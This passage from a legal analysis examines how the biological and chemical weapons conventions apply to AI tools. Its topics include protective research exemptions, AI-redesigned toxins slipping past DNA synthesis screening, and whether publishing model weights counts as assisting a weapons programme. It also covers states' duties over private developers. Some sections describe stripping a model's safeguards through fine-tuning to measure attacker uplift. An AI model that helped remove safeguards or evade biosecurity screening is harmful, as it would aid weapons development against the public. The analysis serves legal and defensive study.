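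Remote laboratories may also help inspectors, because their digital logs could show what someone did with the materials they bought, while paper purchase records show only what they bought. The group noted this possible benefit but thought it depended on how operators design and govern their systems. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group recommended that it monitor the technology, talk to developers and run exercises. Controls by commercial operators would do little against a state that built its own self-driving laboratory, because the state would hold the logs. Such a state would still have to buy robots and chemicals, so monitoring purchases would keep much of its value.

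For now, confirming what a newly designed chemical does requires physical tests. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that members of the working group called this gap between prediction and testing a "potential monitoring control point". If a weapons designer has no laboratory and uses a cloud service to run the tests, the service's operator may be the only outsider who could notice the weapons work.

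## How far do the peaceful and protective exceptions cover AI biodefence work?

A government that designs a dangerous agent will almost always describe the work as defence. Under both treaties, defence is a valid justification in some cases, because nobody can build a detector or a vaccine without knowing what it has to detect or protect against. It is hard to determine how much work on the threat itself this justification allows.

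### The permitted purposes

The BWC makes an exception for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Goldblat reads "prophylactic" as medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation, and "protective" as work on masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. On this reading, a state may not hold biological agents to deter an enemy or to retaliate. "Other peaceful purposes" is open-ended and covers ordinary research and industry.

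Article II(9) of the CWC has four headings:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protective purposes, meaning those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that are unconnected with chemical weapons and don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with a poisonous propellant;
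- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The word "directly" makes the CWC's protective exception somewhat narrower than the BWC's. Testing whether a filter stops a known nerve agent easily qualifies, but it is harder to justify searching for deadlier nerve agents on the grounds that someone may one day need filters against them. Neither treaty limits protective work to civilians, so armies can do it too.

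### What "types and quantities" can limit

A permitted purpose is enough only if the types and quantities of material fit it. A vaccine team can justify a few vials of the microbe it is working on. It would struggle to justify a tank of that microbe, because of the quantity, or a vial of a strain altered to resist treatment, because of the type.

The test's limit on quantity doesn't restrict data that anyone can copy. But if designing a weapon can count as developing it, the test still applies to the agent being designed, and the state needs a justification for developing an agent of that type.

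The number of designs is a poor substitute for the quantity of an agent. Seventy thousand toxin designs may be a reasonable sample for testing software, though the same number of vials of toxin would be very hard to explain. A single design can be more suspicious than that whole set if its makers have also worked out how to mass-produce, store and spread the agent. For data, it makes more sense to ask how far the work went beyond what the protective task needed. This test is an inference from the word "justification", and the parties have never agreed on it as a rule.

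When its project ends, the vaccine team must find another peaceful reason to keep the microbe, but it can keep its designs without one.

### Three secret American projects

In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret US biodefence projects, according to the Acronym Institute. In Project Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small plant from off-the-shelf materials to make simulants, harmless microbes that stand in for anthrax. In Project Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already developed.

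The CIA feared that the bomblet was for sale on the international market and made its own after failing to obtain one, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Intelligence officials said that the model lacked a fuse and other parts it would need to work as a bomb. White House spokesman Ari Fleischer called the American effort "fully in accordance" with the BWC, and Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that all of the work had gone through heavy consultation. But former Clinton administration officials said that coordination was so poor that even the White House did not know the full scope of the projects. Some government experts had argued that the bomblet tests broke the treaty. SIPRI described the projects as an attempt to improve American defences, but also asked whether they were legal.

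The plant is the easiest of the three to defend because it made a harmless substitute, and the BWC's equipment clause covers equipment for using agents, not for making them. The anthrax plan depends on the protective exception. The United States could argue that it needed a small amount of the strain to test its vaccine against an existing threat.

The bomblet is the hardest case, because the words "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" appear only in paragraph 1 of Article I, which covers agents and toxins. Paragraph 2 bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no separate exception for defensive study. The United States therefore has to argue that the bomblet was never such a weapon, since it could not work as a bomb and its makers wanted only to measure its performance. Critics can answer that it copied a device Soviet engineers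 had designed for war. The French text supports the American argument, because *destinés* points to the holder's intent, and nobody intended to attack anyone with the copy.

### May a state create a threat in order to study it?

Analysts call this kind of work threat assessment. Its defenders argue that a country can't wait for an attack to find out whether its vaccine works. Intelligence about foreign programmes is incomplete, they say, and a test may be the only way to learn whether an altered strain resists a treatment or whether a small group could build a weapons plant undetected.

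The objection is that an outsider cannot tell this work from the early stages of an offensive programme. According to *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent*, most biodefence is clearly benign, such as detection, decontamination and the training of emergency workers. The paper calls threat assessment "less credibly defensive", and there is a wide grey area between banned and permitted work. The legal scholar Richard Falk noted in 1984 that only intent separates offensive from defensive research, and that this both invites and conceals abuse. Tom Dashiell, a Defense Department official, replied that a better definition of defensive research "would be extremely difficult", according to an essay on the Federation of American Scientists website.

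Threat assessment can also be self-perpetuating. If one state secretly makes a new agent to study it, a rival that finds out has a reason to do the same. This problem grew after 2001 because biodefence work expanded. Tucker notes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the US government requested about $7.6 billion for civilian biodefence in 2005, compared with $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks, and that the money attracted thousands of academic scientists.

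Article I allows a state to create a dangerous agent for study if it has a justification, and a government can have a good protective reason to make a small amount. But the reason has to concern that particular agent. Copying a strain that a rival is known to have is easier to justify than inventing one that nobody has, because the threat from an invented strain would not exist without the defensive programme.

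### Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

AI developers and government institutes now test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Much of this testing involves nothing dangerous. Researchers at RAND, for example, studied whether AI agents built on language models could operate biological design tools. They asked the models which tools suit which tasks, then gave them "toy tasks", such as navigating the code of two real tools and carrying out basic operations with them.

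Such a test is not weapons development on either the broad or the narrow reading of "develop", because no one in it is working towards an agent. The harder case is a government tester who removes a model's safeguards and trains it further to see how much help a determined attacker could get. This is close to making the resistant anthrax strain, since the tester creates a threat to measure it.

The treaties probably allow this test, because the altered model is neither an agent nor delivery equipment and the purpose is protective. But a resistant microbe can stay in a locked freezer, while anyone who obtains the altered model's weights can copy them. The test may also produce a workable plan for a weapon, which an attacker could use. If the government then passed the plan to its weapons department, the test's protective purpose would not excuse what the department did with it.

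### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

A project led by Microsoft researchers is a well-documented example of protective work. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the software that DNA synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. They wanted to know whether open-source AI tools could rewrite a harmful protein so that the software no longer recognised it but the protein might still work.

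Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. They ran the matching DNA sequences through the screening software without making any of the proteins. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23 per cent of the variants, according to Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025).

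The researchers then worked with the software's makers on patches. Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72 per cent after patching. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives 97 per cent, but only for the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work like the original. The second figure matters more for safety because a broken toxin does no harm if it slips through, but that figure depends on the computer ratings being right.

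In a follow-up study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested designs in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape but lose its activity. The tools of the time could not reliably preserve a protein's activity while evading screening, so the original weakness was probably less serious than the raw detection rates suggest. The stand-ins also matter for the legal argument because they show that researchers could test much of the danger without making a toxin.

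The team kept the project confidential until the patches were in wide use, and even then it did not publish everything. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers must apply to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), for the sensitive data and code. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is sorted into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The organisers can release material later if the risk falls.

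If a government had run this project, it would have a strong argument that the work was protective. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the variants "weren't designed to be more dangerous". The researchers needed a large number of them to measure how often the software failed, and they gave their findings to the companies that could fix it.

A defence ministry could run the same software in secret, find the same weakness, tell no DNA company and keep a list of the toxin designs that pass screening. Even if the designs were identical to Microsoft's, the list could help the ministry evade other countries' controls without improving its own. Keeping it would make it harder for the ministry to claim that the work was protective.

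Secrecy alone does little to show whether work is protective. The Microsoft project ran for about two years before publication, and announcing the flaw on the first day would have been irresponsible. Its claim to be protective is supported by the fact that the people responsible for the defences knew about the project throughout, and that the public learned of it from the researchers rather than from a newspaper, as happened with the American projects of 2001.

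### Mapping the chemicals around known agents

The OPCW may soon do something similar with chemicals. In Recommendation 14 of its 2026 report, the OPCW working group on AI proposed that the organisation's staff, the Technical Secretariat, explore AI tools to "map the chemical space surrounding known chemical warfare agents". The tools could look for new ways to make known agents and their precursors, particularly from chemicals not subject to controls. They could also predict the properties of related chemicals, including toxicity, stability and how easily detectors would find them.

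A weapons designer would want to know nearly all of this. Urbina and colleagues had shown with their 40,000 molecules how quickly software can produce part of such a map. The working group wanted it in order to prepare for future threats. Inspectors who know what an unlisted agent would look like in their instruments have a better chance of recognising it.

The Secretariat's work fits the CWC's protective exception well because it would directly relate to protection against chemical weapons. In any case, the treaty's bans are addressed to states, and the Secretariat exists to help carry out the treaty. A national defence laboratory could fairly cite the recommendation as a sign that experts on the OPCW's advisory panel consider this kind of modelling useful for defence, but not as permission, because the panel only gives advice and the laboratory's purpose may differ from the Secretariat's.

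The recommendation does not specify who may see the map, which would catalogue unlisted poisons and ways to make them. The group did say that the OPCW's proposed general-purpose chatbot should run in a secure system cut off from outside networks, and the map deserves at least as much care.

Some protective work does not require designing threats. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a biological agent so a detector can find it, and others that bind to a virus and might treat the disease it causes. A government that wants a better detector can often start with the first kind. If it says it must generate new agents instead, it should be able to explain why designing the detector's parts or testing it on known agents would not be enough.

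### Training models on restricted pathogen data

A government might also train a model on pathogen data that it keeps from the public, such as the results of experiments on dangerous viruses. It can have very good protective reasons for doing so. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, models trained on biological data can increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments, including which hosts a virus can infect. A health ministry could use such a model to prepare vaccines for variants that have not yet appeared, with no risk of a laboratory leak.

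The same predictions could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Training the model is still not weapons development if nobody plans to make a weapon, and the data are not biological agents. The "types and quantities" test therefore does not limit how much pathogen data a government may collect or how capable its model may become.

Under Article I, a laboratory that held hundreds of dangerous strains would have to justify each of them. The government would not have to justify, under that article, keeping a model trained on data from the same strains, although the model might give a later weapons programme much of the knowledge, if not the material. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* deals with early review of the risks and benefits of biological models. It would be sensible to ask at that stage whether a model needs the restricted data, but neither treaty expressly requires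 such a review.

### What makes a protective claim credible

Several features make a protective claim easier to believe, and the treaties require only some of them.

| Feature | What supports the claim | Is it a legal requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A particular vaccine, detector or screening tool depends on the work | In effect, yes, where the work involves or develops an agent or toxic chemical |
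| Scale | The work stops when the protective task is done | Yes for physical agents and chemicals; for data, only through the ban on development |
| Openness | Other governments know that the programme exists | CWC: yes, through yearly information on protective programmes. BWC: only a political commitment |
| Oversight | People outside the project review its purpose and methods | Neither treaty expressly requires it for protective research |
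| Handling of results | Those who can fix a weakness learn of it, and others have limited access | Neither treaty has a specific rule |

The BWC's parties agreed in 1991 to exchange information on their biodefence programmes each year, but many do not send it. The compromise text for a verification protocol, which the Hungarian chairman Tibor Tóth proposed in April 2001, would have made declarations of certain biodefence facilities mandatory and included visits to randomly selected sites, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* explains. Clarke said the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense", and denied that the American secret projects had anything to do with its rejection. The rejection left openness about biodefence voluntary under the BWC. A state that doubts another's explanation can ask for consultations under Article V.

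Bijl and colleagues propose a way to judge a facility without proving intent. Assessors would score it on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then place it in one of four tiers. A place in the worst tier could justify a formal investigation. The advantage is that governments could discuss concerns about a facility without making an accusation. But a disciplined weapons laboratory might score well on oversight and safety procedures, while an honest but poorly funded vaccine institute might score badly. Assessors would also rely partly on what they can see in a laboratory, such as containment and stored samples. A project that exists only as data has neither, so they would depend more on what the people running it chose to disclose.

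Missing safeguards therefore do not by themselves breach Article I. A secret programme with poor oversight can be lawful if its purpose is protective and its agents are justified for that purpose. An offensive programme remains unlawful even after a thorough legal review. Openness, oversight and legal review still matter because they help other governments judge a purpose they cannot observe.

### Incapacitating chemicals for the police

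The CWC's law enforcement exception creates a separate problem because it allows some deliberate use of toxic chemicals on people. Suppose an interior ministry asks an AI company to design a chemical that would make hostage-takers unconscious with little risk of killing them. The ministry would accept that this is a toxic chemical but say that its intended use is law enforcement.

If police are to spray the chemical and it acts on the central nervous system, the CWC's parties rejected that argument in their 2021 decision. The decision makes no exception for safer drugs, so it would still apply if the ministry replied that the parties were worried about drugs like fentanyl, whose knockout dose is close to a lethal one, and that its software had found something much safer. A software prediction would also be weak support for that claim, because the doses would still be uncontrolled and the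 people exposed may include children and the sick.

The decision doesn't cover a chemical that works on the muscles instead of the central nervous system, or one that police inject with a dart. For these chemicals, the ministry would still have to show that the type and quantity fit law enforcement. It could not use anything in Schedule 1, because states are not allowed to hold those chemicals for police use. Armies could not use the new chemical as a method of warfare, even if it was mild enough to count as a riot control agent.

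If the law enforcement exception does not cover using a spray, it does not cover designing or developing one either. On the broad reading of "develop", a ministry that selects a molecule for such a spray and prepares it for police use is already developing a chemical weapon, even if it wants to save hostages. A government that rejects the 2021 decision would say the ministry is doing ordinary police research.

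## Does publishing a model or design amount to assisting a weapons programme?

Both treaties forbid a state to help with anyone else's weapons programme, so a state can breach either one without having a programme of its own. This matters for AI because governments, companies and scientists often publish models and designs for anyone to download. Someone planning a weapon may be among the users, and the publisher will seldom know.

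### Two clauses that look alike

Under Article III of the BWC, a party undertakes not to transfer the items specified in Article I to anyone, "directly or indirectly". It also undertakes not to "assist, encourage, or induce" certain others, "in any way", to make or acquire them. Article I(1) of the CWC contains both undertakings, in subparagraphs (a) and (d), but its version of the second is much wider.

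| | BWC Article III | CWC Article I(1) |
|---|---|---|
| What a state may not transfer | The agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery in Article I | Chemical weapons |
| To whom | Any recipient whatsoever | Anyone |
| Whom it may not assist | States, groups of states and international organisations | Anyone |
| What it may not help them do | Manufacture or otherwise acquire those items | Anything the treaty forbids to a party, including development and use |

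Casey-Maslen (2018), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, traces clauses of this kind to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids nuclear powers to help other *states* "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. The BWC's drafters used almost the same narrow wording four years later. The CWC's drafters then extended the ban to cover help for individuals and companies.

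The BWC clause also omits "develop", so a government that had only helped another state design an agent might argue that it had not helped to manufacture one. The defence is weak if the other state plans to make the agent, because design is a step towards manufacture and the clause covers help "in any way". This defence isn't available under the CWC.

### A lone actor downloads a model

Suppose a government institute publishes the weights of a biological design tool, hoping that someone with no link to any state will use it to help make a pathogen, and someone does. Article III of the BWC may not prohibit this. Its assistance clause does not mention individuals. Its transfer clause covers any recipient, but applies only to items listed in Article I, and the model is probably not one of them.

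If the same person wanted a toxin, the CWC would also apply, because toxins are toxic chemicals. The CWC prohibits assisting "anyone", so the institute's help would put its state in breach. The gap therefore affects pathogens more than poisons, which makes it more serious because pathogens can spread.

The Fourth Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) clarifies Article III's promise not to transfer weapons but leaves this gap in its promise not to assist. The parties affirmed that the article covers any recipient at "international, national or subnational levels". This could be cited as evidence that there is no gap, but "recipient" is the word Article III uses for transfers. In the same paragraph, the parties still described assistance as going to states, groups of states or international organisations. They also said that governments should consider how to stop individuals and subnational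 groups from acquiring agents and toxins "through transfers".

Other laws cover much of what Article III of the BWC leaves out. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which binds all UN members, requires states to refrain from providing "any form of support" to non-state actors who attempt to develop or acquire biological weapons. A state that published a model to arm a terrorist would breach that resolution even if it had not breached Article III. Article IV also requires states to prevent private work on biological weapons.

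### Is sending a file a transfer?

The obstacle to treating the sharing of a file as a prohibited transfer under Article III is the list of items in Article I, which on the better reading includes neither sequence files nor model weights. The word "transfer" is broad enough, since the parties' understandings on Article III already apply it to scientific knowledge and technology. It also matters little that the sender keeps a copy.

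The strongest argument that sending a file counts as transferring the agent relies on the word "indirectly" in Article III. A recipient with a DNA synthesiser may be able to use the file to make the agent within days, so the sender has arguably delivered the agent by an indirect route. But an indirect transfer normally means sending the agent itself through a middleman, such as a trading company that receives a culture and passes it on. With a file, the recipient makes the agent, and Article III already covers helping a state to manufacture one. If sending instructions counted as transferring the product, the assistance clause would add little to the ban on transfers.

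Some digital acts lead to a physical transfer. If a government orders DNA for a complete virus from a synthesis company and has it delivered to a foreign weapons laboratory, it has transferred an agent, even though it sent only an order. If it supplies a purpose-built sprayer with the release software installed, the software is part of the equipment it has transferred.

A file that does not meet the transfer test can still count as assistance. ICRC's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities* quotes a commentary on the CWC by Krutzsch and others, which says that assistance includes "intellectual support" and "technological-scientific know-how". A design or a trained model easily fits that description. When Australia joined the 1997 landmine treaty, it declared that "assist" meant "actual and direct physical participation", a much narrower reading under which information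 alone would hardly ever be assistance. But most parties to that treaty preferred a broad reading, and the words "in any way" are hard to reconcile with a requirement of physical participation.

### How much help is enough

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has an assistance clause with the same wording as the CWC's. The ICRC proposes that, to count as assistance under that clause, help must contribute significantly to the banned activity or be of a kind that would do so in the normal course of events. The help need not be essential, but a remote or minimal contribution would not be enough.

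*Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan 2016), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, gives two examples that are useful for AI. In the first, a state lets another refuel at its airbase on the way to an illegal attack. This makes the attack materially easier, so it is a significant contribution. In the second, a state gives a foreign police force ten jeeps for traffic control, and the force then uses the jeeps it already had to abuse a rebel group. The donated jeeps are probably not a significant contribution to the abuse.

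A general-purpose model that helps a weapons programme write emails and tidy up its code is like the jeeps. A model trained to predict how toxins behave, given to a laboratory working on toxins, is closer to the airbase. General models are harder to place once they can give expert advice on biology, because the same model can be trivial help to one user and serious help to another. The assessment depends on how much the model added to what the particular programme could already do. If a dozen similar models were already on the internet, one more may have contributed very little.

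### What the state has to know

Everyone agrees that a state breaches the ban if it means to help a weapons programme. It is less clear whether a state does so when it knows that it will help but has other reasons for acting, or when it merely foresees that somebody may misuse what it publishes, and neither treaty addresses these cases.

Lawyers usually start from Article 16 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the general rule on one state helping another to break international law. The helping state is responsible if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and the act would also have been wrongful if it had committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice treated the rule as customary law in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. Moynihan points out a conflict between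 the article and the Commission's own commentary. The article requires knowledge, but the commentary requires the state to give the help "with a view to facilitating" the wrong, which sounds like intent.

According to a summary on the legal website Just Security, Moynihan argues that the difference between the two standards is "more apparent than real". That is persuasive when one government delivers something to another. A state that ships chemicals to a plant it knows is filling gas shells can hardly say that it didn't mean to help. The argument is less persuasive for publication. A government may learn that a hostile programme is waiting to download its new model and still publish it to benefit thousands of hospitals and universities. It knows that it will help the programme but does not aim to, so the choice between the two standards could decide the case.

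Article 16 is only a guide to the treaties. As the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains, the articles set out general conditions of responsibility and leave the content of each obligation to other rules. The treaty clauses differ from Article 16 in several ways:

- Article 16 applies only if the assisted state actually commits the wrong. The ICRC reads the treaty wording as a free-standing ban, which a state can breach even if the weapons programme comes to nothing.
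- Article 16 requires the recipient to be breaking international law. Under the treaty wording, as Casey-Maslen notes, it makes no difference whether the recipient has joined the treaty.
- Article 16 does not cover mere encouragement, whereas both conventions name it.

The ICRC reads the treaty wording as requiring only knowledge. A state must be aware, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that its conduct could contribute significantly to a banned activity. The ICRC's evidence includes the 2017 negotiations of a nuclear treaty, when Sweden proposed inserting "intentionally" before "assist" and other states did not accept it. But after that treaty was adopted, Austria described assistance as measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" banned activities, which is a test of intent. Both examples concern a nuclear treaty that several large CWC parties refused to negotiate,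 so they show what the words can mean but are weak evidence of what the CWC's parties agreed in 1992.

Knowledge still seems the better standard for both conventions, because a state that knowingly supplies a weapons programme for money does what the parties promised not to do. Foresight of misuse is too low a standard, because the developer of almost any capable model can predict that a few users will have bad intentions, as can the editor of a microbiology journal. According to another post on Just Security, an assisting state must know of "specific and future illegality" by the recipient. General awareness that misuse is possible doesn't meet that requirement.

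A government could avoid meeting this knowledge standard through wilful ignorance, by not asking questions. The ICRC partly deals with this by allowing knowledge to be inferred from the facts. If a state supplies enriched uranium to a country with an active nuclear weapons programme, others may presume that it knew what would happen, unless it can show otherwise.

### When a company's release counts as the state's act

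A release breaches the ban on assistance only if it counts as an act of a state under international law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including government laboratories, and for what other bodies do when exercising governmental authority, even if they exceed their instructions. If a scientist at a national laboratory posts a model on the laboratory's website against orders, the state is still responsible.

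International law attributes a private company's conduct to a state only in narrow cases, mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state adopts the conduct as its own. Funding alone is not enough. In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A research grant to an AI company falls far short of such control. Merely owning shares in a company also does not make a state responsible for everything the company does.

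A government grant is an act of the state, even when a private company publishes the resulting model. If a ministry pays a company to publish a model because it knows that an allied weapons programme needs one, the payment may be assistance. Supplying restricted pathogen data or time on a public supercomputer for the same reason may also be assistance.

Legal commentators disagree about whether a state can assist by doing nothing. The ICRC thinks that "in any way" includes omissions. Moynihan reports that the traditional view of Article 16 excludes them, and Casey-Maslen writes that to assist "does not mean to 'permit'". The narrower view fits the BWC better. Britain's 1969 draft used both "permit" and "assist", but Article III kept only "assist". Both conventions also contain a separate duty to restrain private parties, which would be partly redundant if every failure to stop a release were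 assistance.

### The duty to share

Any ban on publishing has to be consistent with the parties' promises to exchange science. Under Article X of the BWC, the parties promise to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes, and they must implement the treaty in a way designed to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development.

Article VI of the CWC confirms each party's right to develop, transfer and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In Article XI, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information. They also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede trade or scientific knowledge in chemistry for peaceful purposes.

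Shearer, Vahey and colleagues (2025), in *BWC Article X*, recount that the Soviet group's 1971 draft introduced Article X, largely copying it from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that it met little opposition. It has since become one of the most contested parts of the convention. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that sanctions and embargoes violate Article X by keeping health and biological supplies from them. The governments they accuse reply that they do not restrict transfers for legitimate work. According to SIPRI, some states deny that the BWC requires the transfer of any particular technology.

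That last position seems right, within limits. "Facilitate" is a weaker word than "provide", so a government that keeps one model private has not broken Article X, but a policy of refusing poorer countries every useful biological model would be much harder to defend. In 1996 and 2006, the parties said that nobody should use Article III to restrict transfers of knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes.

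Article X also helps to settle the mental element. If foreseeing some misuse were enough to make publication unlawful, states could hardly exchange biological information, since most of it could help somebody make a weapon. Requiring knowledge makes the two articles compatible. A state may share widely, but must stop when it knows that a particular recipient wants the material for a weapon, because Article X protects only peaceful exchange.

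Open publication fits this scheme awkwardly because it does not allow a state to choose its recipients. A state that withholds a model or design from the few it would refuse must also withhold it from the many it has promised to help. Controlled access for vetted users, like the arrangement for the sensitive data from Microsoft's screening study, avoids this problem, but developing countries may suspect that the vetting will favour rich ones.

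### A state laboratory publishes a general model

If a national laboratory trains a general-purpose model and publishes its weights, the publication is attributable to the state because the laboratory is part of it. Assistance is hard to establish, however, because the laboratory has no particular recipient in mind, the model's contribution to any weapons programme is likely to be remote, and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention favours sharing. Publishing the weights therefore ordinarily breaches neither treaty.

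If tests before release suggest that the model could give a novice serious help with a pathogen, misuse is easier to foresee and the case for withholding the weights is stronger. The laboratory still does not know of any weapons programme, so it would probably not be assisting one by publishing, though its state might be failing in the separate duty to prevent. The answer could change if an intelligence service reports that a named foreign programme is waiting for this model and has nothing as good. If the state published the model anyway, it would knowingly make a significant contribution to that programme, which is assistance under the knowledge standard no matter how many hospitals also benefit.

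When a supplier learns of a weapons programme matters more for open weights than for most kinds of help. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall a model after its release and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. A state that learns what its reagents are for can stop the next shipment, but a state that has published weights can take down only its own copy, and the programme will have kept one. If the laboratory learns of the programme only after the release, the release was not assistance, but writing an update to fix a problem that the programme had reported would be.

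### A government shares a specialised model with a state it suspects

One government trains a model on restricted data to predict how changes to a virus affect immunity, then gives the model to another government. The recipient says it wants to design vaccines. The donor's intelligence service suspects a weapons programme but cannot prove it.

Here the recipient is a state, so the BWC's assistance clause applies, and the model is specialised enough to make a significant contribution. The case depends on how strong the suspicion is, since a rumour doesn't amount to knowledge. The donor would find it difficult to deny that it knew of a weapons purpose if the recipient has also bought equipment for spreading pathogens, keeps its health ministry away from the project and wants help with a feature that vaccine designers don't need. If the test were intent rather than knowledge, the donor might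 still avoid responsibility by arguing that it meant to help develop vaccines.

The review conferences have given donors a reason to resolve any doubts before a transfer. In 1996 the parties agreed that "transfers relevant to the Convention" should go ahead only when the intended use is permitted. That phrase is broader than the list in Article I and could well include a model. Because the wording is "should", a donor that ignores it has not automatically breached Article III, but it can't easily claim that it wasn't expected to ask about the intended use.

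The donor could also keep the weights and let the recipient's scientists use the model remotely. It would then see some of their work and could cut off access. This is safer, but the donor can no longer claim ignorance if it sees a weapons project developing in its logs. If it then leaves the account open, it is knowingly assisting the project.

### A private company releases open weights

If a private company releases the same kind of model on its own initiative, neither assistance clause applies to its government, because the state has not acted. This holds even if a foreign weapons programme downloads the model and the company expected it to. The government's responsibility depends on what it should have done to prevent the release or the misuse.

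Companies often try to control later use through a licence. Özcan and colleagues report allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this. A licence is evidence of what the company intended, but it does little to stop people running a weapons programme, because they have already decided to break a more important rule.

The company's staff may face criminal charges themselves. Sluiter and Yau's *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* discusses Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. Aiding and abetting requires a contribution to the crime together with intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have trouble applying it to a developer who published a model for everyone,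 rather than selling to a particular customer as van Anraat did, and knew nothing about the eventual criminal.

### A journal publishes a design

A journal that prints the full sequence of a newly designed toxin may contribute more to a weapons programme than one that publishes a model, because a design is more specific and the programme could use it with less work. However, the publication is not normally an act of a state, since most journals are private and university scientists do not usually act for the state.

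If the authors work at a government laboratory, the state is responsible for its own part in the publication. It would have a strong defence if the paper helps others to detect the toxin or treat its victims and the state knows of no weapons programme seeking it. The paper might serve those readers almost as well without the sequence, so printing it may look careless, but carelessness does not show that the state knew of such a programme.

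In 1996 the parties went beyond what the convention requires of states by appealing to scientific communities to support only activities with a peaceful justification and not to support breaches of the convention. The appeal covers editors and authors whom Article III does not bind, but it creates no legal duty for them.

A state could also publish a design to incite an attack. Suppose a government laboratory posts instructions for a nerve agent and calls on people in a rival country to use it. Even if the government knows of no one who will, under the CWC it has tried to "encourage" anyone who reads the post to use a chemical weapon, and the text makes its purpose plain. If the post described a pathogen and addressed only private individuals, the wording of BWC Article III would not cover it.

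## What must states do about private AI developers?

A government does not breach the ban on assisting weapons programmes when a private company releases a model on its own initiative. But both treaties also require governments to control what private people do, and this duty covers more of AI companies' work than the ban on assistance does.

### The duties in the text

Under Article IV of the BWC, each party must take "any necessary measures" to stop anyone from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining the items that Article I bans. It must both "prohibit and prevent" such work. The duty covers the state's territory and any other place under its jurisdiction or control. In a guide for governments, UNODA (2023) calls the article "a complete innovation" because no earlier arms limitation treaty had directly required domestic legislation. Even a country whose constitution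 automatically makes treaties part of its law must adopt measures, since the BWC sets no criminal penalties for courts to apply.

The CWC is more specific. Article VII(1), reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures* page, requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. It must pass criminal laws to that effect and apply them to its nationals abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires states to ensure that people develop, make, transfer and use toxic chemicals and their precursors only for permitted purposes.

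Article VII of the CWC requires each party to prohibit private people from doing anything the treaty forbids to a state. Since states may not help "anyone" make or use chemical weapons, each party must make it a crime for private people to give such help. A developer who knowingly adapts a model for someone planning a nerve agent attack should therefore face prosecution, even though the model is not a chemical weapon. Article IV of the BWC does not mention assistance. A government may still need a similar offence to prevent private work on biological weapons, but that argument depends on the word "necessary" in the article.

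The treaties also differ on conduct abroad. The CWC requires each party to extend its criminal law to its nationals' acts abroad, but only for "natural persons", meaning human beings. According to a brief for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, Hong Kong's draft chemical weapons law included a clause on acts outside the territory to meet this requirement. An engineer who moves overseas to train a model for a chemical weapons programme therefore remains subject to the criminal law of a home country that is a party, but the treaty does not require the same for a company's foreign subsidiary. Article IV of the BWC has no rule on nationals. A text before the 2011 BWC Review Conference included a request for governments to cover both people and companies of their nationality wherever they act, but only "if constitutionally possible".

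Security Council Resolution 1540 places a parallel duty on all UN members to outlaw and control weapons work by non-state actors.

### Can Article IV require rules for a lawful model?

A government could argue that Article IV does not apply to AI models, because it refers back to the items in Article I and a model is probably not one of them. On this view, a state meets its obligation under Article IV by outlawing private biological weapons and prosecuting anyone who makes them.

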